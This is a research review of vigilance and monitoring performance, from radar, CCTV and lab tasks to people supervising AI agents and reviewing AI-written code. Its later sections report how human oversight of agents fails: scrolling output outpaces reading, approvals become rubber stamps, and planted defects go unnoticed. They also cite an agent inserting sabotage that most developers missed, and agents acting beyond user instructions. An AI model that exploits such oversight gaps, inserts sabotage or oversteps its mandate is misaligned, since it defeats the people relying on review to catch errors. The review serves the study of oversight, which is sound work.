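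Later pooled results also count against a general improvement. See and colleagues' 1995 analysis, as Klein and Feltmate present it, separates sensory tasks from cognitive ones. In their table, sensitivity fell by an average of about 0.5 across 39 cognitive conditions and 0.7 across 97 sensory ones, in units of the variability within each experiment. Nearly all of this difference came from tasks with fast events in which everything needed for the judgement was on the screen. When people had to compare fast events with a remembered standard, sensitivity fell about equally in both kinds of task.

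Darr's thesis compared two simulated tasks done by the same 68 students. The results suggest that complexity lowers detections but also reduces false alarms and the decline. But the tasks also differed in the type of judgement they required and in how closely they resembled real work, so the smaller decline may have had little to do with complexity.

Skill may matter more than complexity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1981 experiment in which Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could find certain targets automatically. Performance stayed steady on those targets and declined only on tasks that still took deliberate effort. This might explain why someone can monitor a familiar but crowded screen for hours. It does not easily explain why Adams's and Thackray's results differ, since both gave observers a single signal that never changed.

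### Two tasks at once

A recent study shows that the answer can depend on which part of the job researchers measure. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested 123 people across two experiments. Participants watched letters on one screen and pressed a pedal for every letter except X. On a second screen, they used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a target that moved from side to side. They did both tasks for about 12 minutes, with instructions to treat them as equally important.

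In the first experiment, people pressed correctly for about 98% of letters throughout, but they responded steadily more slowly. They also got better at holding back for the X and then got worse, except when letters came at a medium pace. On many of the measures, tracking improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. In the second experiment, correct presses stayed steady when letters came slowly but rose and then fell when they came quickly.

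These results do not show that the second task sped up the decline. Everyone did the letter task by itself before doing the two tasks together, so practice or fatigue could explain any difference, and Rann and Almor warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. Responses also slowed in parts of the letter task when it was the only task. The task was very unlike waiting for a rare signal, because 80% of letters required a response.

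The mixed results are still relevant to work with several displays. An operator can keep up on one screen by giving less attention to another, so measuring only the first screen would show no decline. Adams found something similar within a single display, where the delay in noticing a change grew most for aircraft far from the others.

### Sensitivity and the number of sources

In 1979 Parasuraman classified published experiments by the sense involved, whether people watched one source or several, the event rate, and whether people had to compare each event with a remembered standard. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell only in tasks that combined fast events with a remembered standard, and even then not always. The number of sources did not seem to matter.

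This is useful but indirect evidence against a strong general effect. The experiments differed in many other ways, and the classification treated all displays with more than one source alike, so it could not show whether eight sources are worse than two. It also covered only sensitivity, so it could not show whether extra sources lead to more lapses, greater caution or slower scanning. See and colleagues later found losses of sensitivity in many more kinds of task than Parasuraman had, so his list of conditions that do not matter is also less certain.

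### What still needs explaining

Adams's and Thackray's results are closer than they look. If average delays on Thackray's busiest radar screen grew by about a third, as the longest ones did, they rose by roughly two seconds in two hours, compared with one second in three hours in Adams's experiment. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, chance could account for a difference of that size. The increase from 8 to 22 seconds in Howell and colleagues' experiment is much harder to reconcile with Adams's result.

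Memory may be part of the reason. An observer could recognize Adams's F or Thackray's 999 at any time just by reading it. A new symbol on Howell's grid looked like the others, and a missing one left only an empty space, so the observer had to remember the previous arrangement. Someone who overlooked a change at first might then remember the altered grid as the normal one, and so keep missing the change even though it stayed on the screen.

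Memory alone does not explain why more frequent signals removed the decline, since extra changes should make the arrangement harder to remember. Frequent signals may have encouraged people to keep checking. An experimenter could separate these explanations by marking each changed symbol for some observers and not others, varying the number of symbols and the signal rate, and recording every delay. If memory is the main problem, the marks should remove most of the extra decline on crowded grids even when signals are rare.

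## Multi-panel displays at work

A security camera operator may have up to 50 screens to watch at once and be responsible for as many as 175 cameras, according to *See no evil*, a review of research on surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues. At half a second per screen, looking at all 50 takes 25 seconds, so the operator will miss many brief events. But trained staff know where trouble usually starts and what it looks like, and many real events last longer than laboratory signals.

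### Walls of cameras

In 1973, Tickner and Poulton had people watch simultaneous pictures from prison cameras and report suspicious events. *How Effective is Human Visual Surveillance Performance?* (Sulman, Sanocki and colleagues, 2008) used a more artificial display. Each picture contained two to four moving objects, and observers reported any object that entered a small "forbidden" square in the middle. The table shows the percentage of events people detected. The prison figures come from *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2017).

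| | 4 pictures | 9 pictures | 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison cameras (Tickner and Poulton) | 83% | 84% | 64% |
| Moving objects (Sulman and colleagues) | 80% | 40% | not tested |

Increasing the number of pictures from four to nine did not affect detections in the prison task but halved them in the moving-object task. The scanning formula can produce both results because extra pictures cause no misses until scanning them all takes longer than an event lasts. If observers detect about 84% of the prison events they look at in time, that point comes at about 12 pictures. For the moving objects, with a rate of 80%, it comes between four and five. Each figure is fitted to a single result, so this doesn't test the formula, but it does show why a number of screens that is safe in one control room may be far too many in another.

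Stainer and colleagues studied what makes several pictures hard to watch at once. In their first experiment, 15 students searched one, four or nine photographs of city centres for a change. One photograph kept alternating with a copy that lacked a single item, such as a van or a chimney, and a brief blank between the two versions hid the flicker. The change was harder to find when there were more photographs. Later experiments showed that the difficulty came from the total amount of visual information, whether it was in one scene or spread across several. People also found an important item in nine scenes faster than a minor item in four.

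Nine views of empty corridors may therefore be easier to watch than four views of crowds. The students' task was easier than a camera operator's in one respect, because they knew something was changing and could search for up to four and a half minutes.

Experienced operators seem to avoid the full wall of screens when they can. Stainer and colleagues cite their earlier finding that operators prefer to view one camera at a time on a separate monitor. This lets them inspect a scene properly, but they have to choose the right camera. Hodgetts and colleagues describe operators who choose based on recent experience and personal bias, for instance following young men in hooded sweatshirts while something more serious may be happening on another screen.

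### Trained camera operators

In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015), 42 full-time camera operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video, looking for four kinds of behaviour. They detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

The operators as a whole showed no decline over the 90 minutes. Donald and colleagues then divided them by the type of surveillance they did at work. Generalists got worse during the video, as novices did, while specialists performed steadily for the first hour and then improved. The specialists' advantage needs to be replicated, because the researchers split the operators after testing them and the groups were small. Low overall performance is the more serious problem, and shorter shifts alone would not solve it.

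Donald and Donald (2014) reported in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* that almost a quarter of participants in the same task visibly disengaged during the first half-hour, while a third never disengaged. Most participants switched between engagement and disengagement. Those who disengaged detected less, though people who found the task difficult may also have been more inclined to give up.

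People can also miss an obvious event on a single screen while following another event on it. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, compared 84 infantry personnel who monitored cameras as part of their duties with 87 people who had never done so. Everyone watched one view of an alley and described anything suspicious aloud. Near the end, a group of people pushed each other, appeared to make a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the background for nine seconds. Some viewers saw a version in which she left a parcel on the ground, and others saw one in which she was dressed as a pirate.

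Afterwards, 66% of viewers failed to correctly report the woman in the background. The miss rate was 79% for the pirate and 55% for the woman with the parcel. Even when any mention of a figure in the background counted as a correct report, 39% still missed her. Yet all 20 people in a pilot test saw her when told to look for her.

Neither experience nor the length of the watch reliably affected these misses, although some viewers saw 42 minutes of a mostly empty alley before the fight and others saw only one minute. The fight may have drawn back viewers whose attention had drifted, so this is weak evidence that long watches do no harm.

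Experience may also change how people respond to what they notice. University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* describes an experiment in which people watched 80 one-minute clips of places such as car parks and nightclub entrances. Trained operators took slightly longer than untrained observers to label behaviour suspicious, perhaps to avoid false alarms. An experienced operator who is slow to report something may therefore not be inattentive.

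### Air traffic controllers

Professional controllers do better than students on a simulated radar screen, but they also slow down. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's)*, tested 16 instructors with an average of more than ten years' field experience. The display resembled the one in Thackray and colleagues' experiment with 4, 8 and 16 aircraft, but always showed 16 aircraft. For two hours, the controllers looked for altitudes outside a set range. Twenty of these signals appeared each hour, and each stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

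The controllers missed 2 of 640 signals. Sixteen students from an earlier study had missed between 13 and 23 of the same number and taken longer to find the rest. Both groups slowed by a similar number of seconds in the last half-hour. Because the controllers were faster to begin with, their slowdown was probably at least as large in proportion.

Thackray and Touchstone suggest that 90 minutes may be the longest people can sustain attention evenly on such a task. The figure is rough because they averaged results over half-hours and tested only one session length. The decline would matter little when the controller has a minute to notice a problem, though they worry that lower alertness could slow the response to a real emergency.

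The researchers also tried to make some controllers complacent. Half of the controllers corrected each wrong altitude themselves. The others expected the computer to correct it and had to act only if the computer failed, which it never did. The second group tended to report signals more slowly, but the difference was not significant. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone still had to find the signals themselves, so the experiment did not test the effect of relying on a computer to find them.

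### Noticing a change and judging it

In *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, Thackray and Touchstone (1988) tested which part of the job gets worse. They had 48 students look for two kinds of signal among 16 aircraft. One was three X's in place of an aircraft's altitude. The other was two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Neither altitude looked unusual by itself, so students had to compare them. Each signal lasted up to 90 seconds.

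Students never missed the X's, found them in 9.2 seconds on average, and did not become reliably slower during the two hours. The average time to find matching altitudes rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half-hour to 28.8 in the last, and misses rose from 4% in the first hour to 13% in the second.

Although students got worse at noticing matches, they did not get worse at judging them. After finding a match, they had to decide whether the two aircraft were flying towards each other. This took about six seconds throughout, and errors stayed at 1 to 2%. Students also did not become reliably worse at remembering which matches they had dealt with, following the correct procedure or moving the cursor.

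The contrast between the two signals is good evidence that the difficulty of a comparison can affect how much performance declines over time as well as its overall level. The same people watched for both signals at the same time on the same screen. The time they took to find a signal rose by 45% for the signals that required a decision and did not reliably rise for the others, a difference that holds whether the change is measured in seconds or percentages. This also counts against Adams's idea that making a decision about each signal keeps people alert.

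The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of aircraft. Eight aircraft on one flight path form 28 pairs, so the two paths contained 56 pairs, but X's could appear in only 16 places. With four aircraft on each path, there would have been 12 pairs. This may help explain a 1985 result that Thackray and Touchstone describe, in which misses of matching altitudes rose during the watch with 16 aircraft but not with 8. Operators of a plant panel face the same problem if a fault shows only as a disagreement between two gauges.

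Video recordings suggested that students were looking at the screen when they missed a match. Thackray and Touchstone could score 40 of the 98 misses, and in 39 of those the student's eyes were open and scanning. They had to leave out some misses because the student's seating position hid the face or eyes, so students who had turned or slumped may be underrepresented.

In *Maintaining Vigilance on a Simulated ATC Monitoring Task Across Repeated Sessions*, Schroeder, Touchstone and colleagues (1994) gave 20 students a similar two-hour task on three separate days. If a student did not report a matching pair of aircraft within 26 seconds, the pair flashed, a tone sounded, and the researchers counted a miss. Students improved from the first day to the third, but misses were most common in the last half-hour of every session.

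The average detection time for matches that students found before the alarm did not change between the first and second hours. Schroeder and colleagues took this as a sign of occasional lapses, not general slowing. The cut-off at 26 seconds makes that conclusion doubtful. If people have the same chance of noticing a match in every second, and their average time rises from 20 seconds to 29, misses increase from 27% to 41%, but the average time for matches found before the cut-off rises only from 10.3 seconds to 11.1. An experiment with 20 people could easily fail to detect such a small change.

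Students also had to report small triangles that stood for unidentified aircraft, and practice made them faster only near the centre of the screen. Average times there fell from 19 seconds on the first day to about 9 on the third, while times near the corners went from 25 seconds to 29. Over the three days, students missed 5 triangles near the centre and 22 near the corners. An operator who seems skilled at monitoring a wall of screens may likewise still be slow to notice signals on the outer ones.

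### Watching video from several drones

Watching more videos at once may increase false alarms before it reduces detections. *Multi-Aircraft Video* (Plantz, Warfield and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which people looked for ground targets in one, two or four videos from small drones. The number of videos had no significant effect on how many targets they found, but with more videos they raised more false alarms and generally became less confident.

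The ten-location calculation predicts this pattern for an observer who keeps the same cut-off however many videos there are. A supervisor who counts only successful detections would conclude that the extra videos do no harm, even though someone else has to check the false reports.

In the later experiment, 16 staff at an Air Force base looked for trucks, vans and other targets in five-minute trials. They identified 78% of targets with one video and 68% with four. The footage differed between the two conditions, so the number of videos may not explain the difference. The trials in both studies were too short to show whether performance declines faster with four videos.

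### Flashing and coloured targets

Flashing and colour make a signal more salient without requiring more effort from the observer. In *Effects of Monitoring Under High and Low Taskload*, Thackray and Touchstone (1990) tested both as ways to mark unexpected aircraft entering controlled airspace. Schroeder and colleagues report that a plain green, non-flashing symbol was the hardest to detect in that study, so they made their own triangles green and non-flashing.

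Flashing and colour cues work only while they are unusual. One flashing symbol stands out on a still screen, but if ten flashed at once, each would be harder to notice. Colour cues also depend on the observer's eyesight, and Mertens, Thackray and Touchstone later tested coloured symbols on people with deficient colour vision.

An operator who is dealing with a flashing symbol may not notice a less conspicuous event elsewhere. Designers therefore need to measure how well operators detect events that are not marked by a flash, as well as those that are.

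### Displays that change shape

A configural display combines several readings into one figure whose shape changes when there is a fault, so the observer can check one shape instead of several numbers. For example, a designer could plot six temperatures as the corners of a hexagon, scaled so that the hexagon is regular when all six are normal. If one temperature rises, its corner sticks out.

Szalma (2011), in *Workload And Stress In Vigilance*, compared a polygon with two bar graphs, one with bars on a shared baseline and one with bars starting at different heights. Configural displays improved performance when people had to identify a midpoint, but not when they had to monitor individual variables. A shape may mainly help people see relations between readings, and not help them read a single value, which they first have to pick out from the figure.

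Szalma concluded that such displays can also reduce the decline. But stress rose during the watch in every condition, and the display format did not affect it. Better scores alone therefore do not justify a longer shift.

The choice of shape also determines which faults are easy to see. A regular hexagon stays regular if all six temperatures rise together, so the observer would have to notice that it had grown. A fixed outline of the normal hexagon would help.

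### Moving sources closer together

Shrinking displays lets them sit closer together. Plantz and colleagues tested videos at full size and at half the width and height, which is a quarter of the area. People found about as many targets at either size, but the targets were large objects such as vehicles. People could still miss a faint or distant event in a smaller image with fewer pixels.

Borders between screens seem to matter little. Stainer and colleagues cite an experiment in which dividing one scene into four windows did not impair detection. In their own third experiment, it made no difference whether the four quarters of a display came from one scene or from different ones. Removing the frames from a video wall may therefore help less than removing irrelevant pictures.

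Merging sources reduces the number of places the operator has to check. For example, a computer can replace ten status lights with one that turns red when any of the ten sources fails, so the operator can check them all at a glance. But the operator then has to open another view to find out which source failed, and a light that is already red won't show a second failure.

### Alarms that direct the eyes

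An alarm that points to the right place can prevent most of the drop in performance caused by extra screens. In Stainer and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who knew which photograph would change did as well with several photographs as with one. The radar results suggest that a computer could also help by comparing every pair of altitudes and marking any match, which would make the signal that students increasingly missed as obvious as the X's.

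The alarm needs to show where to look. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (Aghaei, Burns and Morita, 2011) tested a belt that vibrated from time to time to keep people attentive. Among the first 98 participants, who watched or listened for changes in duration, the vibration gave no significant benefit, while a rest break helped. Each of the eight combinations of task and treatment had only about 12 people, so a modest benefit from the vibration remains possible.

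Stainer's participants had perfect information about the location, but real alarms can be wrong. Hodgetts and colleagues note that video software performs poorly when people block each other from view or wear similar colours, and that it misses some events and reports harmless ones.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when real events are rare. An alarm might catch 90% of events and go off in 1% of uneventful minutes. On a radar task with 20 signals an hour, it would produce 18 correct alarms and fewer than one false alarm an hour. In a control room with one real incident a week, it would produce about 100 false alarms a week. Operators who learn that nearly every alarm is false have good reason to respond slowly.

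*Hotspot* describes a surveillance display that makes false alarms quicker to dismiss. A small central view collects the events the software has detected, and the original videos surround it. The operator can check the alarms at a glance and still see every camera's video. But the inattentional blindness results suggest that people who concentrate on the centre may overlook events around it, so keeping the original videos visible is only a partial safeguard.

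An alarm does not help an operator find the events it misses, and may make them harder to find by drawing attention elsewhere. Suppose an operator finds 70% of events unaided and then receives an alarm that flags 30% of all events. Even if the operator catches every flagged event, total detection will fall unless the operator still finds at least 57% of the others. If the alarm flags only events the operator would have found anyway, it adds no detections, and any distraction lowers the total.

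### A second watcher

When two people monitor a display together, one can catch signals the other misses. At Fort Bliss in Texas, Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, had Army trainees watch a light that moved around a ring of 20 lamps and report whenever a lamp failed to light. In the first of 14 experiments, 42 trainees watched for 90 minutes, with 24 signals an hour. Some worked alone, others sat in pairs and could talk about anything except the signals, and a third group could discuss the signals too.

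Bergum and Lehr scored the third group as teams. The teams kept detecting most signals for the whole session, while trainees working alone got worse after the first half-hour. Trainees who sat together but could not discuss signals also got worse, and did not do significantly better than those working alone.

The team scores could have stayed steady even if the individuals became less alert. If each member of a two-person team goes from detecting 90% of signals to detecting 70%, and they miss signals independently, the chance that at least one of them detects a given signal falls only from 99% to 91%.

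Two watchers also produce more false alarms, but they do better than one person who becomes more willing to report. The table shows an invented example in which everyone has the same sensitivity.

| | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 70% | 1% |
| One watcher with a lower cut-off | 79% | 2% |
| Two independent watchers, either of whom can report | 91% | 2% |

Real partners are unlikely to be fully independent. In two further experiments with ten pairs each, the scores of people who sat together were strongly correlated (0.71 and 0.77), although they could not discuss signals. They may have distracted or encouraged each other. A second watcher adds little while both are looking away during a conversation. Bergum and Lehr did not report false alarms, so their results do not show how much extra checking the teams would have caused.

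A second watcher requires a second salary. Breaks may be cheaper, since trainees who worked alone but rested for ten minutes after each half-hour also kept their detection rate nearly constant, at both 24 and 6 signals an hour. Somebody else has to watch during the break, but one relief operator could serve several desks. When an event must not be missed, a second watcher still has an advantage over breaks, because even a fresh observer misses some signals.

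### Differences that limit transfer

Training helps most clearly when people have practised on similar displays. Controllers did well on simulated radar, and specialist camera operators did better than generalists, but general camera experience did not help infantry personnel notice an unexpected person in an alley. Years of control-room experience are therefore a poor predictor of how well someone will monitor a new dashboard.

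Laboratory observers usually know exactly what counts as a signal, but Hodgetts and colleagues report that managers may simply tell camera operators to "look out for incidents". Operators who have to decide what is suspicious need longer to check each screen, so they can check fewer screens in the same time. They may also see an event clearly but wrongly decide that it does not matter, and a larger or brighter screen would not prevent that kind of miss.

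Operators can also move around, talk and control cameras, while Schroeder's students wore electrodes and a head-mounted sensor in front of one console. Freedom to move may reduce fatigue, but people who look away can miss brief signals. Controllers' other duties, talking to pilots and reading flight records, make the job less monotonous than the simulation but take their eyes off the radar.

The largest difference is probably that real signals are rarer. The radar experiments had about 20 signals an hour, while a guard watching a shop at night may see no incident for weeks. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Many real threats are far rarer than that, so people are likely to detect them less often than they detect signals in the laboratory.

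Managers cannot easily correct these rates from their own records. A control room with one known incident a month provides only 12 cases a year, and it has no record of incidents that nobody noticed. To measure how many events operators miss, someone has to stage realistic events at known times without warning them.

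## Long streams of machine output

People also look for rare problems among many ordinary lines when they read server logs, security alerts or AI-written code, or when they supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. But text usually stays where it is and readers usually set their own pace, so some findings about monitoring tasks apply to this work much better than others.

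### Errors in text as signals

A red error message from a failed command is salient, but a wrong number in a fluent paragraph usually isn't, because it has the same typeface, grammar and tone as a correct one. Its salience depends partly on the reader. Someone who remembers a contract price of $40,000 may notice "$400,000" immediately, while someone who never knew the price could read the sentence repeatedly without noticing the error.

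Readers rarely know where an error will be. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which human annotators marked the single step with the decisive mistake, which can be anywhere in a long record. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for one task. At 20 words a sentence, an error could be in any of 160 sentences, which is 7.3 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely.

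Suppose a reader skims those sentences with a d' of 3 for each and accepts false alarms on 1% of sound records. The formulas from the ten-location calculation give a detection rate of about 21%, compared with 75% if the reader knew which sentence to judge. But because text persists, the reader can also mark many doubtful sentences and check each one, which reduces misses but takes more time.

Because the text stays available, irregular timing should also do less harm, though rarity may still matter. But some errors have to be caught in time, because reading the record of a deleted file later won't bring the file back.

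Software has already picked out the suspicious events in a queue of security alerts, so an analyst mostly has to judge them. A real attack can go unreported because the analyst dismissed the alert or had not yet reached it. Gyles and colleagues found little decline in performance on their cybersecurity task, but the numbers in that task changed quickly, whereas an analyst can usually keep an alert open and look for more evidence.

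### Following six agents

Developers already supervise several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, of whom eight usually ran three sessions at a time and one had run eight sessions.

Imagine a person who follows six agents, each in its own window. Every step stays visible for 60 seconds before newer output pushes it off the screen. If the person checks the windows in turn, the chance of catching a wrong step is the scanning formula for several displays multiplied by q, the chance of recognising the error on looking at it:

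P(caught) = min(1, T / (N × s)) × q

T is the time a step stays visible, N is the number of agents, and s is the time per check. Longer checks raise q but leave less time for the other windows. The values of q in the table are invented.

| Time per check | Wrong steps that get a look | Recognised when looked at | Caught if output scrolls by | Caught if output waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
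| 20 s | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 40 s | 25% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

When output scrolls by, spending 20 seconds on each check is no better than checking more quickly, and spending 40 is worse. If each agent instead waits for approval, the person looks at every step, so more careful checking always helps. Following three agents instead of six would also help, because the person could then spend 20 seconds on each check and still look at every step.

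A taller window keeps each step visible for longer. This helps if a check takes the same time however much text is on the screen, as when the person is looking for a red error message. If the person has to read everything in the window, a taller window makes each check longer in the same proportion, and the benefit disappears. The share of output the person can read then depends only on reading speed, writing speed and the number of agents:

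share read = reading speed / (N × writing speed)

Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents write about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, and they convert average adult reading speed to about 5.3 tokens per second. At 40 tokens per second per agent, a person could read only 2% of what six agents write. If the agents spent 90% of their time running tests and wrote nothing during that time, the person could read 22%. These figures are based on reading speed for ordinary prose, and code is probably slower to read.

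Waiting for approval slows agents down. Suppose each agent works for 60 seconds before it needs approval, and a person takes 20 seconds to check each step. One agent would finish a step every 80 seconds, but with six agents the checks alone take two minutes a round, so each agent finishes a step only every two minutes. The person is always busy and can speed up the work only by checking less carefully or by approving steps without looking.

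Real supervisors check windows in turn and also respond to agents that ask for help, but they can miss these requests. Eleven of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment said they had missed changes in an agent's status in their earlier work.

### Planted errors in AI-written code

The most informative experiments plant errors and count how many of them people find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a "silent" defect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

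They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They were often confident in the code when they missed one, giving 34 of the 43 failures a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each failure occurred:

| What happened | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
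| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In at least 14 of the 43 cases, people had made a specific test or found the defect, so inattention poorly describes what went wrong. The general checks are harder to classify. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds, which rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Someone who only reran the example may have been careless or may not have thought of refunds.

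Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% of those in the hardest task. More experienced programmers fixed more defects, as one would expect if the tasks require knowledge as well as attention. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect.

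People following several tasks at once can miss even simple errors. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ran three web tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the other two tasks contributed to the missed errors.

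Long and colleagues cite a larger experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, so a salient signal doesn't ensure that people act on it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval experiments test what happens when output waits for a person's decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. For example, a user might allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the request looks harmless, so to spot the violation the reviewer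 has to know that the agent put raw data in the file several steps earlier.

Each group of 20 people saw a different amount of information. The d' values below come from each group's pooled decisions, with a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
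| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

Refusals of harmful requests rose by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last. If d' had stayed at 1.3 and people had only become readier to refuse, the increase would have been about 12 points. Most of the gain therefore came from people getting better at telling harmful requests from the rest. Even a fully attentive person could not have recognised some of the harmful requests without the user's instructions or the log.

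The advantage of the consequence statement over the log is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven and spent roughly eight seconds on each decision.

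Another group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model sent them, including all seven that went too far. Unwanted actions made up 70% of their prompts instead of 39%, but they blocked only 54% of those actions. A third group wrote general rules in advance, such as "ask before spending money". They saw 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the third group separately and the rules affected which requests they saw. But there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

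In many of these cases, people probably noticed what they were approving. Every prompt described the action in plain language, and 88% of the people who approved each action allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. They may have thought the call was a good idea, but Yan counted it as a miss because the user had not asked for it.

### Records of inspection at work

Company records can show how often people inspect machine output, but not how many errors go unnoticed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company that wanted to double its engineers' output. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated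 review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and spread it over more pull requests, like the person with six windows. Comments are only a rough measure of care, though, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

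The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the share reflects only the problems that somebody found.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. That would be reasonable if about 93% of requests were harmless, but alarming if half were harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

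Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps individually. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the output as it scrolls by. People who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

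Anthropic has since moved the default in the same direction. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans would send permission decisions to an automatic classifier unless the user changed the setting.

### Detection over a long session

None of these studies measured whether people catch fewer errors the longer they review machine output, so the idea that they do is an inference from other monitoring tasks.

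Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing for a decline in performance, but its participants improved overall, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds, however, they saw how their first-round solutions had done, and some concluded that the tasks contained traps. Feedback and practice could have hidden any decline.

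The order of the tasks may have had a shorter-lived effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. We would expect this if a failure makes people look harder and a single success reassures them. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the two groups did partly different tasks.

Other studies measure workload or speed. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when people tried to understand code, because they also had to manage the assistant and compare its output with their own understanding. In Long and colleagues' experiment, 16 developers supervised coding agents for two 20-minute blocks, one with a dashboard and one without. They finished 63% more tasks per minute with the dashboard, but they did not have to review the code. *AgentGUI*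 (2026) presents another interface for supervising agents and leaves for future work experiments in which people steer several agents live.

There is more reason to expect performance to decline over a session with scrolling output, where wrong steps can vanish before anyone reads them, than with documents that people read at their own pace. But performance can also decline when signals stay visible. Thackray and Touchstone's students missed more matching altitudes as their session went on, although each match stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. Reviewers also have to compare what they read with something else, such as a requirement they remember. A tired reviewer could slow down and catch as many errors as before, or keep up the pace and catch fewer, so an experiment would need to record both speed and misses.

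### Highlights and summaries

Highlighting a doubtful passage makes it more salient and shows the reader where to look. The main risk is that an unhighlighted error looks safer than it would if nothing were highlighted.

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people an interface with highlighted evidence, a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, were correct. They judged four with this interface and four with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. They were right about 77% of answers with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, but they did not catch more of the wrong answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 either way, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary record.

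The interface reduced the average time people took to find the errors they caught from 271 seconds to 230. It also made them more confident when they missed an error, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may be part of the reason, since it showed a green tick for any requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. The list of assumptions seems more promising because it directs readers to the agent's guesses. It could have shown them that the aquarium price was an estimate.

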